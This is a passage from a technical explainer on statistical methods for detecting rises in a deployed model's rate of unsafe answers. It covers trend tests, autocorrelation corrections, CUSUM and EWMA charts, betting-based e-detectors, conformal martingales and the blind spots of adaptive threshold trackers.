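How slow a rise the operator can detect depends on the number of probes, the number of prompts in each and the base rate. For a Cochran-Armitage test with a one-sided level of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable weekly rise in the failure rate is about

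2.49 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m* × *n*(*n*² − 1)/12) ),

where *n* is the number of probes, *m* the number of prompts per probe and *p* the average failure rate. The next table uses an average rate of 3%.

| Weekly probes | 200 prompts each: rise per week | 200 prompts each: rise over the series | 1,000 prompts each: rise per week | 1,000 prompts each: rise over the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.34 points | 4.0 points | 0.60 points | 1.8 points |
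| 8 | 0.46 | 3.2 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| 52 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the smallest slope the test can detect. Lengthening the series from eight probes to 13 has the same effect, because extra weeks add data and give the trend more time to develop. However, a longer series delays the alarm. With 200 prompts a week, a rise of 0.08 points a week takes half a year to detect, and by then the failure rate has risen by two points.

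The least-squares slope in the example, 0.375 points a week, is below the limit for eight probes. If the true rate rose that fast and the prompts were independent samples, the Cochran-Armitage test would detect the rise about 65% of the time.

With eight noisy probes, the Mann-Kendall test is weaker. At a rise of 0.46 points a week, *S* averages about 15 but must reach 16 to be significant, so the test detects the rise only about half the time. The test also needs at least four probes to reach significance at the 5% level, because three values rise in order by chance one time in six. With four probes, only an unbroken rise is significant, which happens by chance one time in 24. Splitting the same 1,600 prompts into 16 half-weekly probes of 100 gives the Mann-Kendall test more values to compare, but makes almost no difference to the Cochran-Armitage test.

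Operators can also find the required number of probes by simulation. PNNL describes a program that starts with four probes, generates 1,000 artificial series with the chosen slope and noise, and counts how many times the Mann-Kendall test detects the trend. It then changes the number of probes until the test detects the trend in the target share of series.

Hydrologists, who use the Mann-Kendall test on river flow and rainfall, have studied its power in the same way. In *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2020) simulated trends with slopes between 0.001 and 0.1 standard deviations of the noise per step, half of them below 0.01. The test detected about 40% of these trends with 50 values, 60% with 100, 80% with 200 and 98% with 400. The slope in the example is much steeper, about 0.3 standard deviations a week, so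 eight probes can be enough.

Wang and colleagues recommend longer series, or a significance level of 10% instead of 5% where missing a trend would have serious consequences. With eight probes, the 10% level lowers the required *S* from 16 to 12. This raises the false-alarm rate of a single test from 3% to about 9%, and repeating the test weekly raises the chance of a false alarm further.

### Why correlated probes produce false trends

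All the p-values so far assume that the probes are independent when nothing has changed. But successive probes may be correlated. The grader may be strict for a few weeks and then lenient for a few. An operator who replaces a quarter of the prompts each week reuses most of the difficult ones in the next probe. One high count then tends to follow another, and the series drifts up or down for a while without any lasting change. Such a drift would be unlikely if the probes were independent, so the test can give it a small p-value.

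Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, measured the effect on artificial series with no trend. They generated 1,000 series for each combination of length, from 20 to 150 values, and correlation between neighbouring values, from 0 to 0.9. The share of false trends rose steadily with the correlation and hardly depended on series length, so collecting more probes doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, a correlation of 0.3 raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 15%. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the standardised test statistic was 13.2 instead of 1, which implies false trends in more than half of the series.

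Correlation doesn't shift the average of *S* away from zero when there is no trend. It only spreads the values of *S* more widely. A correction published by Hamed and Rao in 1998 therefore leaves *S* alone and multiplies its variance by

1 + [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))] × Σ (*n* − *i*)(*n* − *i* − 1)(*n* − *i* − 2) ρ(*i*),

where ρ(*i*) is the correlation between the ranks of values *i* probes apart. For eight probes, the term in square brackets is 2/336, and the three products multiplying ρ(1), ρ(2) and ρ(3) are 210, 120 and 60.

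Suppose the operator knows from a long quiet period that the correlation between probes is 0.5 at one week apart and falls geometrically, to 0.25 at two weeks and so on. The factor is then 1.86, which raises the variance of *S* in the example from 64.3 to 119.5. *z* falls from 2.49 to 1.83, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.034. If the correlation started at 0.3 and also fell geometrically, the p-value would be 0.019. If it started at 0.7, the p-value would be 0.053, and the upward trend would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

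The operator usually has to estimate the correlations, and a real trend also makes neighbouring values similar. The usual procedure therefore subtracts the Theil-Sen line first, then calculates the correlations from the ranks of what remains. R Documentation's *mmkh* describes a common implementation, in which the correction uses only statistically significant correlations.

Eight values are far too few to estimate the correlation between neighbours reliably. Subtracting the Theil-Sen line from the example leaves values that happen to zigzag, with an estimated correlation of −0.70, just strong enough to count as significant. The correction would then reduce the variance of *S* from 64.3 to 8.3 and raise *z* from 2.5 to 6.9, which is implausibly high for eight noisy counts. An operator with a short series should take the correlation from earlier data, and should not let a negative estimate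 make the test less strict.

The correction remains unreliable for somewhat longer series. In simulations by Yue and colleagues, it reduced the rate of false trends, but with 20 or 50 values the rate was still well above the intended 5%. Collecting 50 values from weekly probes takes nearly a year. With 150 values, the rate was slightly below 5% for most levels of correlation.

Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, tests a series of 100 values with no trend and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. The ordinary Mann-Kendall test gave a p-value of 0.00007 for a downward trend. The correction for autocorrelation multiplied the variance by 3.5 and raised the p-value to 0.033, which is still significant at the 5% level. One series is not enough to tell whether the corrected test gives false alarms too often, because even a perfect test at that level flags one trendless series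 in 20.

An alternative called pre-whitening removes the correlation before the test. It subtracts *r* times the previous value from each value, where *r* is the estimated correlation between neighbouring values. Yue and colleagues found that this brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% in series without a trend. But it also shrinks a real trend, from a slope of *b* per step to *b*(1 − *r*), and the trend inflates the estimate of *r*. They therefore recommend removing the trend before estimating the correlation. Wang and colleagues regard choosing among such methods as a compromise between false alarms and missed trends, and think the choice should depend on which error is worse in each case.

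### Overlapping windows

Operators can create correlation by smoothing the data. Suppose an operator replaces each week's failure rate with the average of the latest four weeks and runs a trend test on eight of these averages. Neighbouring averages share three of their four weeks, so their correlation is 0.75 even if the weekly counts are independent. A Cochran-Armitage test that treats the averages as separate samples has a false-alarm rate of about 13% instead of 5%. The weekly counts are the right input because the test already averages over the noise.

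Some warning methods need windows because they look for a trend in a statistic, such as the variance, that can't be calculated from a single observation. Ecologists use these methods to anticipate the sudden collapse of, for example, a fish population. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Researchers calculate the variance in a moving window and measure its trend with Kendall's τ, which is *S* divided by the number of pairs. τ is 1 when every value is higher than the one before, about 0 when there is no trend, and 21/28 = 0.75 for the eight probes.

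Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, tested how window length affects τ. They simulated 400 runs of a harvested population under constant conditions, so any trend was due to chance. τ was far from zero more often with longer windows. When the window grew from 5% to 50% of the series, the share of runs exceeding the same value of τ rose from 10% to 40%. A fixed cutoff on τ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the window length.

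They then simulated 400 runs that did approach a tipping point. With 2,000 or more observations per run, the values of τ were mostly positive, as they should be. With 200 or fewer, they were spread almost evenly around zero, as for random data. One reason is that the average population level was also changing. The analysis has to remove that change before measuring the variance, and with few observations this can remove the signal too.

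Chen and colleagues also checked Hamed and Rao's correction in 200 stable runs with 12,000 observations each and a window of 100. τ varied much more across runs than the formula for independent data predicts. The corrected formula, calculated from a single run, came close to the actual distribution of τ. It did about as well as fitting a time-series model and simulating from it, and took far less computing time. The test used very long series from a simple system with normally distributed noise, so it does not contradict the poor results for short series.

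Even with a correct p-value, a rising τ may fail to separate systems that are about to collapse from stable ones. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted two models, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, to each of three data sets. They simulated 500 series from each model and set the cutoff on τ so that 5% of the stable series exceeded it. They compared τ with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the tipping-point model fits a series than the stable model does.

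| Data set | Observations | Collapses detected by a trend in variance | Collapses detected by the likelihood method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three cases, testing for a trend in variance detected collapses no more often than it raised false alarms. Lowering the cutoff until the test caught 90% of collapses raised the false-alarm rates in the three cases to 49%, 81% and 93%. One stable series had a τ of 0.7 for another common warning sign, rising correlation between neighbouring values.

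The ice-core result suggests that the problem lay more in the statistic than in the data, because the likelihood method separated the same simulated series without error. That method had an advantage, since the series came from the very models it compares. But those models also satisfy the assumptions behind the variance trend, so the trend was tested under favourable conditions too. Trends are easier to test in direct counts of failures than in variances, because each weekly probe makes a new measurement of the failure rate.

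Two warning signals can also have the same high τ but differ in how reliably they give advance warning. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that suddenly begin to move in step. Two signals, each measured on a few well-chosen oscillators, both had an average τ of 0.76 before the transition. A second method raises an alarm only when an accelerating curve fits the signal clearly better than a straight line in three successive windows. It detected the transition in advance in 90% of runs with one signal and 100% with the other. The method's false-alarm rate is unknown because every simulated system was approaching a transition.

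## How can a monitor be checked after every probe without piling up false alarms?

A trend test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any change is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The chance is lower for tests on overlapping windows, because they share much of their data, but it still grows with every week of monitoring.

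Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, measured this effect on simulated streams of zeros and ones in which the share of ones was always 60%. They calculated a lower limit on that share with a textbook formula that should set the limit too high at most 10% of the time. The formula stayed within 10% when the sample size was chosen in advance. When they recalculated the limit as the data came in, it had soon been too high at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

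The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests. Each of 52 weekly tests then gets about 0.1%. The eight-probe series from the trend tests, with 4, 3, 5, 6, 5, 8, 7 and 9 unsafe answers out of 200, had an exact Mann-Kendall p-value of 0.4%, which would now be too high to raise an alarm. If monitoring has no planned end, the shares have to keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each test, which leaves 0.005% for the tenth, and also tried reducing it more slowly. Both gave looser limits than the betting methods described below, because dividing the error this way ignores how much data successive tests share.

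### Adding up the excess

Cumulative charts replace the separate tests with one running total. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. After each probe with *x* unsafe answers, the operator updates

*W* = max(0, *W* + *x* − *k*).

The reference value *k* lies between the normal count and the count the operator wants to detect. If four unsafe answers a week are normal and six would be a problem, *k* = 5 is a natural choice. Counts above five raise *W* and counts below five lower it. *W* never falls below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later rise. The table also includes two related charts.

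| Week | Unsafe answers | CUSUM | EWMA | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

The operator chooses the alarm level based on the average time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length. If the true rate stays at 2% and the answers are independent, the average run length is about 43 weeks for an alarm at *W* = 5 and about 450 weeks for an alarm at *W* = 10. The alarm would have gone off in week 7 at the lower level and in week 8 at the higher one. If the rate suddenly doubled to 4%, *W* would rise by an average of three a week, so using the higher level would delay the alarm by about two weeks. If the rate rose only to 2.4%, there would be an average of 4.8 unsafe answers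 a week, which is still below *k*, so the alarm would go off only by chance.

These run lengths depend heavily on the normal rate. If the operator estimated 2% from four earlier probes, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the true rate could easily be 2.5%. The average run length at *W* = 10 would then be about 30 weeks instead of 450. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, allows for this uncertainty when choosing the alarm level. He simulates many future series without a change, drawing the normal level for each from the range of values that fit the reference data. He then picks the alarm level at which the desired share of these series sets off an alarm within a fixed period.

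The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent counts more weight. Each new value is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the latest count. The table uses λ = 0.2 and starts from the normal count of 4. In a stable system, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.66, so a limit three standard deviations above normal is 5.98. The average passes this limit in week 8. A smaller λ detects small, lasting rises better but reacts more slowly to large ones.

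The Page-Hinkley test works like CUSUM but doesn't need to be given a normal count. It compares each new count with the average of all counts so far plus an allowance, which is one answer in this example. By week 8 the average has risen from 4 to 5.9, so the test measures less than half the excess that CUSUM does.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process measures evidence as the winnings in a game that is fair if nothing has changed. Suppose the usual rate of unsafe answers is 2%, and the operator starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each answer. Each answer multiplies the capital by the answer's probability at a 4% unsafe rate divided by its probability at a 2% rate. An unsafe answer therefore doubles the capital, and a safe one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.9796. If the unsafe rate is still 2%, the expected factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 = 1, so the operator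 can't expect to gain. If the rate has risen to 4%, the capital tends to grow.

Timans and colleagues write the bet in a more general form. If *z* is the loss at one step, between 0 and 1, and ε is the tolerated risk, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(*z* − ε).

The bet size λ may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 1.02, this is the same bet as above.

The alarm limit comes from Ville's inequality (1939). As long as nothing has changed, the expected capital never exceeds 1, whatever stopping rule the operator uses. If the operator stops when the capital reaches 20, the expected capital is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 5%, however long monitoring goes on and however often the operator looks. In general, an alarm set at 1/α has a probability of at most α of ever going off falsely.

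For a week with *x* unsafe answers out of 200, the factor is 2^*x* × 0.9796^(200 − *x*). The next table applies it to the eight probes.

| Week | Unsafe answers | Factor for the week | One bet from week 1 | Average over eight start weeks | Sum over all starts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.039 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
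| 4 | 6 | 1.17 | 0.026 | 0.75 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.015 | 0.59 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 8 | 4.89 | 0.073 | 1.90 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.39 | 0.17 | 4.4 | 34 |
| 8 | 9 | 9.97 | 1.7 | 44 | 349 |

The single bet ends at 1.7, below the limit of 20. It lost more than 98% of its capital in the first five weeks, when the rate was still close to normal, and the later gains did little more than recover that loss. A bet that started in week 6 would have ended at 117, but the operator can't pick the start week after seeing the results without losing the guarantee.

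Before monitoring begins, the operator can divide the capital equally among eight bets, one for each possible start week. Each share stays in cash until its week comes. An average of fair bets is fair, so the limit is still 20, and the average reaches 44 in week 8. Spreading the capital this way always leaves the operator with at least one eighth of what betting it all on the best start week would have given.

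The choice of rate to bet on also matters. In the long run, a bet on 4% almost certainly loses money if the true rate is below about 2.9%, even if that is higher than normal. A single bet on 3% from week 1 would have ended at 23, just over the limit, because the average rate over the eight weeks happened to be 2.94%. The average over start weeks depends less on this choice, ending at about 40 for a bet on 3% and 44 for a bet on 4%. An operator can also split the capital between several rates.

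The calculation so far assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If similar prompts fail together, one unsafe answer makes the next more likely, and bets on single answers are no longer fair. Placing one bet a week on the share of unsafe answers avoids this problem. The general formula then applies with *z* = *x*/200, and the guarantee requires only that the expected share is at most 2% given the results of earlier weeks. But betting this way makes the test much weaker. With λ = 25, half the largest bet that can't make the capital negative, a bet from week 1 ends at 4.6 and the average over start weeks ends at 3.8, both too low to set off the alarm.

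### Lifetime limits and average intervals

Dividing the capital among eight start weeks works only if the operator plans to stop after eight weeks. For monitoring with no planned end, *When Your Model Stops Working* gives the bet that starts at step *t* 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) of the capital. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. In the example, the total ends at 15 instead of 44, below the limit of 20, because the bets from weeks 4 to 8 started with so little. Seven or more unsafe answers in week 9 would raise it above the limit.

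The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure doesn't divide the capital at all. Each week it adds a new bet with a full unit of capital, so if *M* is the total and *e* the week's factor,

*M* = *e* × (*M* + 1).

The last column of the table contains this sum, which passes 20 in week 7, a week before the average does. But the operator now adds a unit of capital every week, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to the total, and in an endless stream the sum will generally reach any limit by chance eventually. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a different guarantee. After *n* weeks without a change, the operator has put in *n* units and the bets have no expected gain, so the expected total is at most *n*. If the alarm goes off at 20, the total is at least 20 at that moment, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks.

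An e-detector is any running total that satisfies this condition. If we take the maximum over start weeks instead of the sum, we get a form of CUSUM, in which *M* = *e* × max(*M*, 1). The same guarantee holds because the maximum never exceeds the sum.

An average of 20 weeks between false alarms is a weak guarantee, because independent weekly tests at the 5% level already achieve it. The e-detector improves on those tests by combining evidence across weeks. An operator who wants at most one false alarm every 20 years on average has to raise the limit to about 1,000.

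The next table compares the methods on a system whose unsafe rate is normal at first and then jumps to 4%. The delays are rough estimates based on the average growth of the bets, rounded up to full weeks. The first two methods have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum runs for an average of at least 1,000 weeks before a false alarm.

| Quiet weeks before the change | One bet from week 1 | Shares of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) | Shiryaev-Roberts, limit 1,000 |
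|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 52 | 44 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 520 | 418 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

The single bet has to win back everything it lost while the system was normal, so its detection delay grows in proportion to that quiet period. With weighted start times, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, any method's delay must grow at least as fast as that logarithm, even when the exact distributions before and after the change are known. A guarantee on the average run length instead permits a constant delay, but false alarms then recur.

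The two guarantees can use the same number but mean different things. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors models that predict which home loans will be repaid early. One of its tests multiplies evidence from a fixed start, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20 when nothing has changed. A second test restarts every month and is guaranteed to run for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm. In simulations of twelve years without a real change, the second test raised a false alarm in only 6% to 7% of runs, far fewer than its guarantee allows.

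Xu bases both tests on which loans are repaid early, given the total number repaid early, so a wave of refinancing can't trigger them by itself. On data from 2016 to 2025, the restarting test detected in April 2018 that the scores of a model frozen in 2015 had become less closely related to repayment. The fixed-start test, which tested for a much larger decline, stayed below its limit, as expected for a model that stayed within the tolerance over the whole period.

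### When the normal rate is only an estimate

In the example, the operator knows the normal rate is exactly 2%. If the normal rate is really 2.5%, the weekly bet's expected factor is 2.8 instead of 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this problem with the alarm rule that Zhang and colleagues later used with automatic labels. The rule compares a lower bound on the error rate since deployment with an upper bound on the earlier rate plus a tolerance.

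Each bound gets half of the permitted false-alarm probability. Suppose the operator found 20 unsafe answers in 1,000 before deployment and permits a 5% chance of a false alarm. The upper bound on the normal rate is then about 3.1%. Even with no tolerance, the eight probes could not set off the alarm, because their average rate is below 3.1%. The evidence of a rise in the earlier calculation depended heavily on treating the normal rate as known to be 2%.

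Podkopaev and Ramdas want the monitor to ignore changes that do no harm. They trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then showed it distorted ones. They set the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzag lines over them did not consistently set off the alarm. Shifting the digits sideways or up and down did, although to a person this is arguably the least serious distortion. In a second test, a model gave sets of possible labels for photographs with three levels of artificial fog. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered the share of sets containing the right label by more than the five percentage points they tolerated.

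The method also works when the error rate drifts gradually, but then it needs a more general lower bound on the average error rate so far. The betting-based bound, which is generally tighter only for small samples, assumes that every case since deployment has the same expected loss. Both bounds require losses to stay within a fixed range, because if a single loss could be arbitrarily large, no finite sample could bound the average without further assumptions.

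How soon such a test can raise an alarm depends on the size of the increase. For a related method that restarts its estimates, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is inversely related to the rise in average loss. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to streams where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same general class.

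E-detectors can also work without a model of how the data vary. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game over eight seasons. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points, and tested whether the team's average had risen from −1 or less to more than 1. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games, or about twelve regular seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

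### Ranking each new score among the old ones

Conformal test martingales use only scores, so they don't require a known normal rate or outcome data. The operator ranks each new score among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores. The operator then divides the rank by the number of scores to get *p*, with a small random adjustment that spreads it evenly between 0 and 1. A monitor can then bet on high or low ranks.

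*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the factor 1 + *b*(*p* − 0.5), where *b* is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks and 0 for no bet. A score with *p* = 0.9 multiplies the capital bet on high ranks by 1.4 and the capital bet on low ranks by 0.6. The monitor starts with a third of its capital on each option and, after every score, redistributes 1% of the total equally among them. No score can multiply the capital by more than 1.5, so a hundredfold increase takes at least twelve scores, however extreme the change.

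The method was tested on models that predict the quality of white wine. After 1,000 white wines, the stream switched to reds. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm when the model was a random forest, a common type of model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The last row uses only the wine's distance from the training examples and doesn't involve the model.

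| Score | Plain martingale, limit 100 | Shiryaev-Roberts, limit 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual minus predicted quality | 70 | 64 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its direction | 222 | 203 |
| Distance from the nearest training example | 29 | 27 |

The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of alarm rule. The distance score raised the alarm fastest, but it would also react to unfamiliar wines that the model predicts well. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum was slightly faster than the plain martingale even with a limit 10,000 times as high, probably because the plain martingale had lost most of its capital on the white wines.

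Ranking against all past scores has another drawback, which Liu and colleagues call contamination. Suppose that after 1,000 normal scores, every new score is higher than all of those 1,000. The first new score has a *p* of about 1. After 1,000 new scores, the next one ranks above all the old scores but only about half of the new ones, so its *p* is 0.75 on average. After 5,000, the average is 0.58. The new scores look less unusual as they accumulate, and if the capital hasn't reached the limit by then, it may never reach it. Vovk and colleagues saw this with some scores, when the capital stopped growing partway through the red wines.

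A fixed reference sample solves the problem, but it doesn't match the true distribution exactly. Its average rank may be slightly off, and a monitor could then win steadily by betting on the sampling error. The method of Liu and colleagues therefore reduces the payoff of every bet by the largest plausible error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a standard bound on this error is 0.043. The bets gain on average only if the average rank moves more than that from 0.5, so smaller changes remain undetectable however long they last. The total chance of a false alarm is guaranteed to be just under 10%, which combines a 5% chance that the sampling error exceeds the bound with a 5% chance of a false alarm from the bets.

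Like the weighted bets above, the method starts a new bet at every step, then learns how much to stake on high and low ranks. An earlier method, which used a fixed reference but learned from the whole stream, had a median delay about nine times as long for a change after 4,000 normal scores as for an earlier change. The new method's delay hardly grew, and after 4,000 to 8,000 normal scores it detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier methods. Its computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of scores, which could become a burden in a long deployment.

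### Adjusting to harmless changes in the users

A conformal test martingale reacts to any change, including one that makes the system's work easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patient population becomes younger. If the model handles young patients well, an alarm is unnecessary.

WATCH runs two martingales, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that one detects a change, WATCH trains a small classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses its output to reweight the old scores. If the share of young patients has doubled, the scores of earlier young patients count twice as much. The main martingale then ranks each new score against the reweighted scores. It grows only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or if the reweighting doesn't fit. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation has probably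 changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data.

In a test on medical spending, the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges became too wide, containing the true value more often than the intended 90%. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH narrowed the ranges and raised no alarm. In a test on photographs that became brighter, WATCH again raised no alarm for a mild change that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did raise one when 70% of the images were severely altered.

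Prinster and colleagues also compared how long the methods took to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They gave the methods either the same 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm or the same average run length of 20,000 cases. The table gives the average delay in cases.

| Data | WATCH, 1% lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% lifetime limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length 20,000 |
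|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the lifetime limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Under the run-length guarantee, which allows tests to restart, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the three data sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test reacts only when the prediction ranges miss the true value more often, while WATCH reacts to any change in the scores that reweighting can't explain. Restarting Podkopaev and Ramdas's test after every case takes computing time that grows with the square of the number of cases. The version that processes 50 cases at a time takes much less computing time and had delays of 197 to 289 cases.

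The first four versions of the paper stated the central theorem without an assumption it needs, which is that changes in the data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They report that the experiments are unaffected, because the assumption holds for the kind of change that WATCH tests for.

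### Monitoring calibration

PITMonitor, the method in *When Your Model Stops Working*, applies ranks and weighted start times to a model's stated probabilities. For each outcome, it calculates the probability the model had given to lower values. If a model gave a 70% chance that a delivery would take less time than it actually took, the result is 0.7. For a well-calibrated model, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but PITMonitor only requires that their distribution stays the same. It ranks each number among the earlier ones, divides the ranks into 100 bins, and bets more on bins that have filled faster than the others.

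The paper tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was sudden, gradual, or confined at first to some of the inputs before spreading to more. The comparison included seven detectors from a software library, all at their default settings. One of them, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when it differs too much from the newer part.

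| Method | Streams with a false alarm | Changes detected | Mean delay, sudden | Mean delay, gradual | Mean delay, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 case | 6 cases | 70 cases |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream in which it hadn't already raised a false alarm, and its false-alarm rate was below the guaranteed limit of 5%. ADWIN did better on every measure, but its guarantee covers only a single window, so its false-alarm rate could rise in longer streams. Page-Hinkley raised a false alarm in almost every stream, and three other detectors did so in more than 90%. Their default settings probably didn't suit the noise in these data, and an operator who set the alarm level from the average run length would get very different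 results. Some detectors also needed a yes-or-no signal, so the paper split errors at the median, which counted half of all normal cases as mistakes.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change began. The estimate was off by 1.2 cases on average for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For expanding changes it was off by about 1,800 cases, because PITMonitor tended to place the start at the last and largest stage.

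The streams had at most 2,500 normal cases before the change, and PITMonitor would have more trouble detecting a change after a longer normal period. The histogram of earlier ranks would be slow to adjust, and cases from after the change would gradually mix with the earlier ones used for ranking, so the evidence could weaken before it reached the limit. The paper suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the histogram.

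### After the alarm

Most of these methods stop at the first alarm, but an operator may have to keep the system running while someone repairs it. In the eight-probe example, the CUSUM value *W* is 10 when the alarm goes off. If the unsafe rate returned to 2% the next day, *W* would fall by only about one a week, so it would stay above zero for roughly ten weeks unless the operator reset it.

Ross calculates the probability that the process is currently normal, rather than the evidence that it has ever changed. His example is a hospital that has to stay open while its performance is under review. The method allows for repeated switches between normal and abnormal periods and updates the probability after every observation. It compares new data with a reference sample from before monitoring began and never adds later observations to that sample, because they could change what counts as normal.

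## Which slow rises does an adapting monitor miss?

Unlike Ross's method, a quantile tracker lets later observations change what counts as normal. *The Price of Self-Calibration*, an August 2026 preprint by Abdou-Raouf Atarmla, calculates how many alarms the tracker raises before it has adjusted to a change.

Atarmla checked the results only in simulations. These used a target alarm rate α of 10%, a step size η of 0.05 and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The step size is therefore a twentieth of a standard deviation, compared with half of one in the made-up monitor. The examples below use the same settings and give every change in standard deviations.

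### Jumps and climbs

Suppose every score jumps by δ permanently. To count the extra alarms, Atarmla compares two trackers that receive the same noise, one with the jump and one without. The tracker with the jump behaves as if its scores were unchanged and its threshold were δ lower. Whenever a score falls between the two thresholds, only the tracker with the jump raises an alarm. Its threshold then rises by η(1 − α) while the other falls by ηα, so the gap shrinks by η. After about δ/η extra alarms the gap closes, and the two trackers then have the same alarm rate.

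In the simulations, a jump of 0.5 produced exactly ten extra alarms in each of 50 runs, and a jump of 3 produced exactly 60. If δ is not a multiple of η, the count can differ from δ/η by up to one. The count doesn't depend on how long the new level lasts, so a model that has become permanently worse causes no more extra alarms once the threshold has caught up.

If the scores instead climb steadily by *c* per step, the threshold has to climb at the same average speed. Its average rise per step is η times the excess of the alarm rate over α, so the alarm rate settles at

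α + *c*/η.

With *c* = 0.001, this is 12%, no matter how high the scores climb. The next table compares the tracker with a threshold fixed at its starting value.

| Steps since the climb began | Total rise in the scores | Alarm rate, original threshold | Alarm rate, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 39% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 76% | 12% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 99.7% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 100% | 12% |

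The total number of extra alarms is again the final height divided by η. A climb to 8 produces 160 extra alarms, but they are spread over 8,000 steps that also produce 800 ordinary alarms. A jump of 4 produces only 80 extra alarms, but by a rough calculation more than 70 of them come within 200 steps. In one of the simulations, the alarm rate over a moving window peaked at 26% after a jump of 4 and then returned to 10%. During a climb to 8, it never exceeded 14%.

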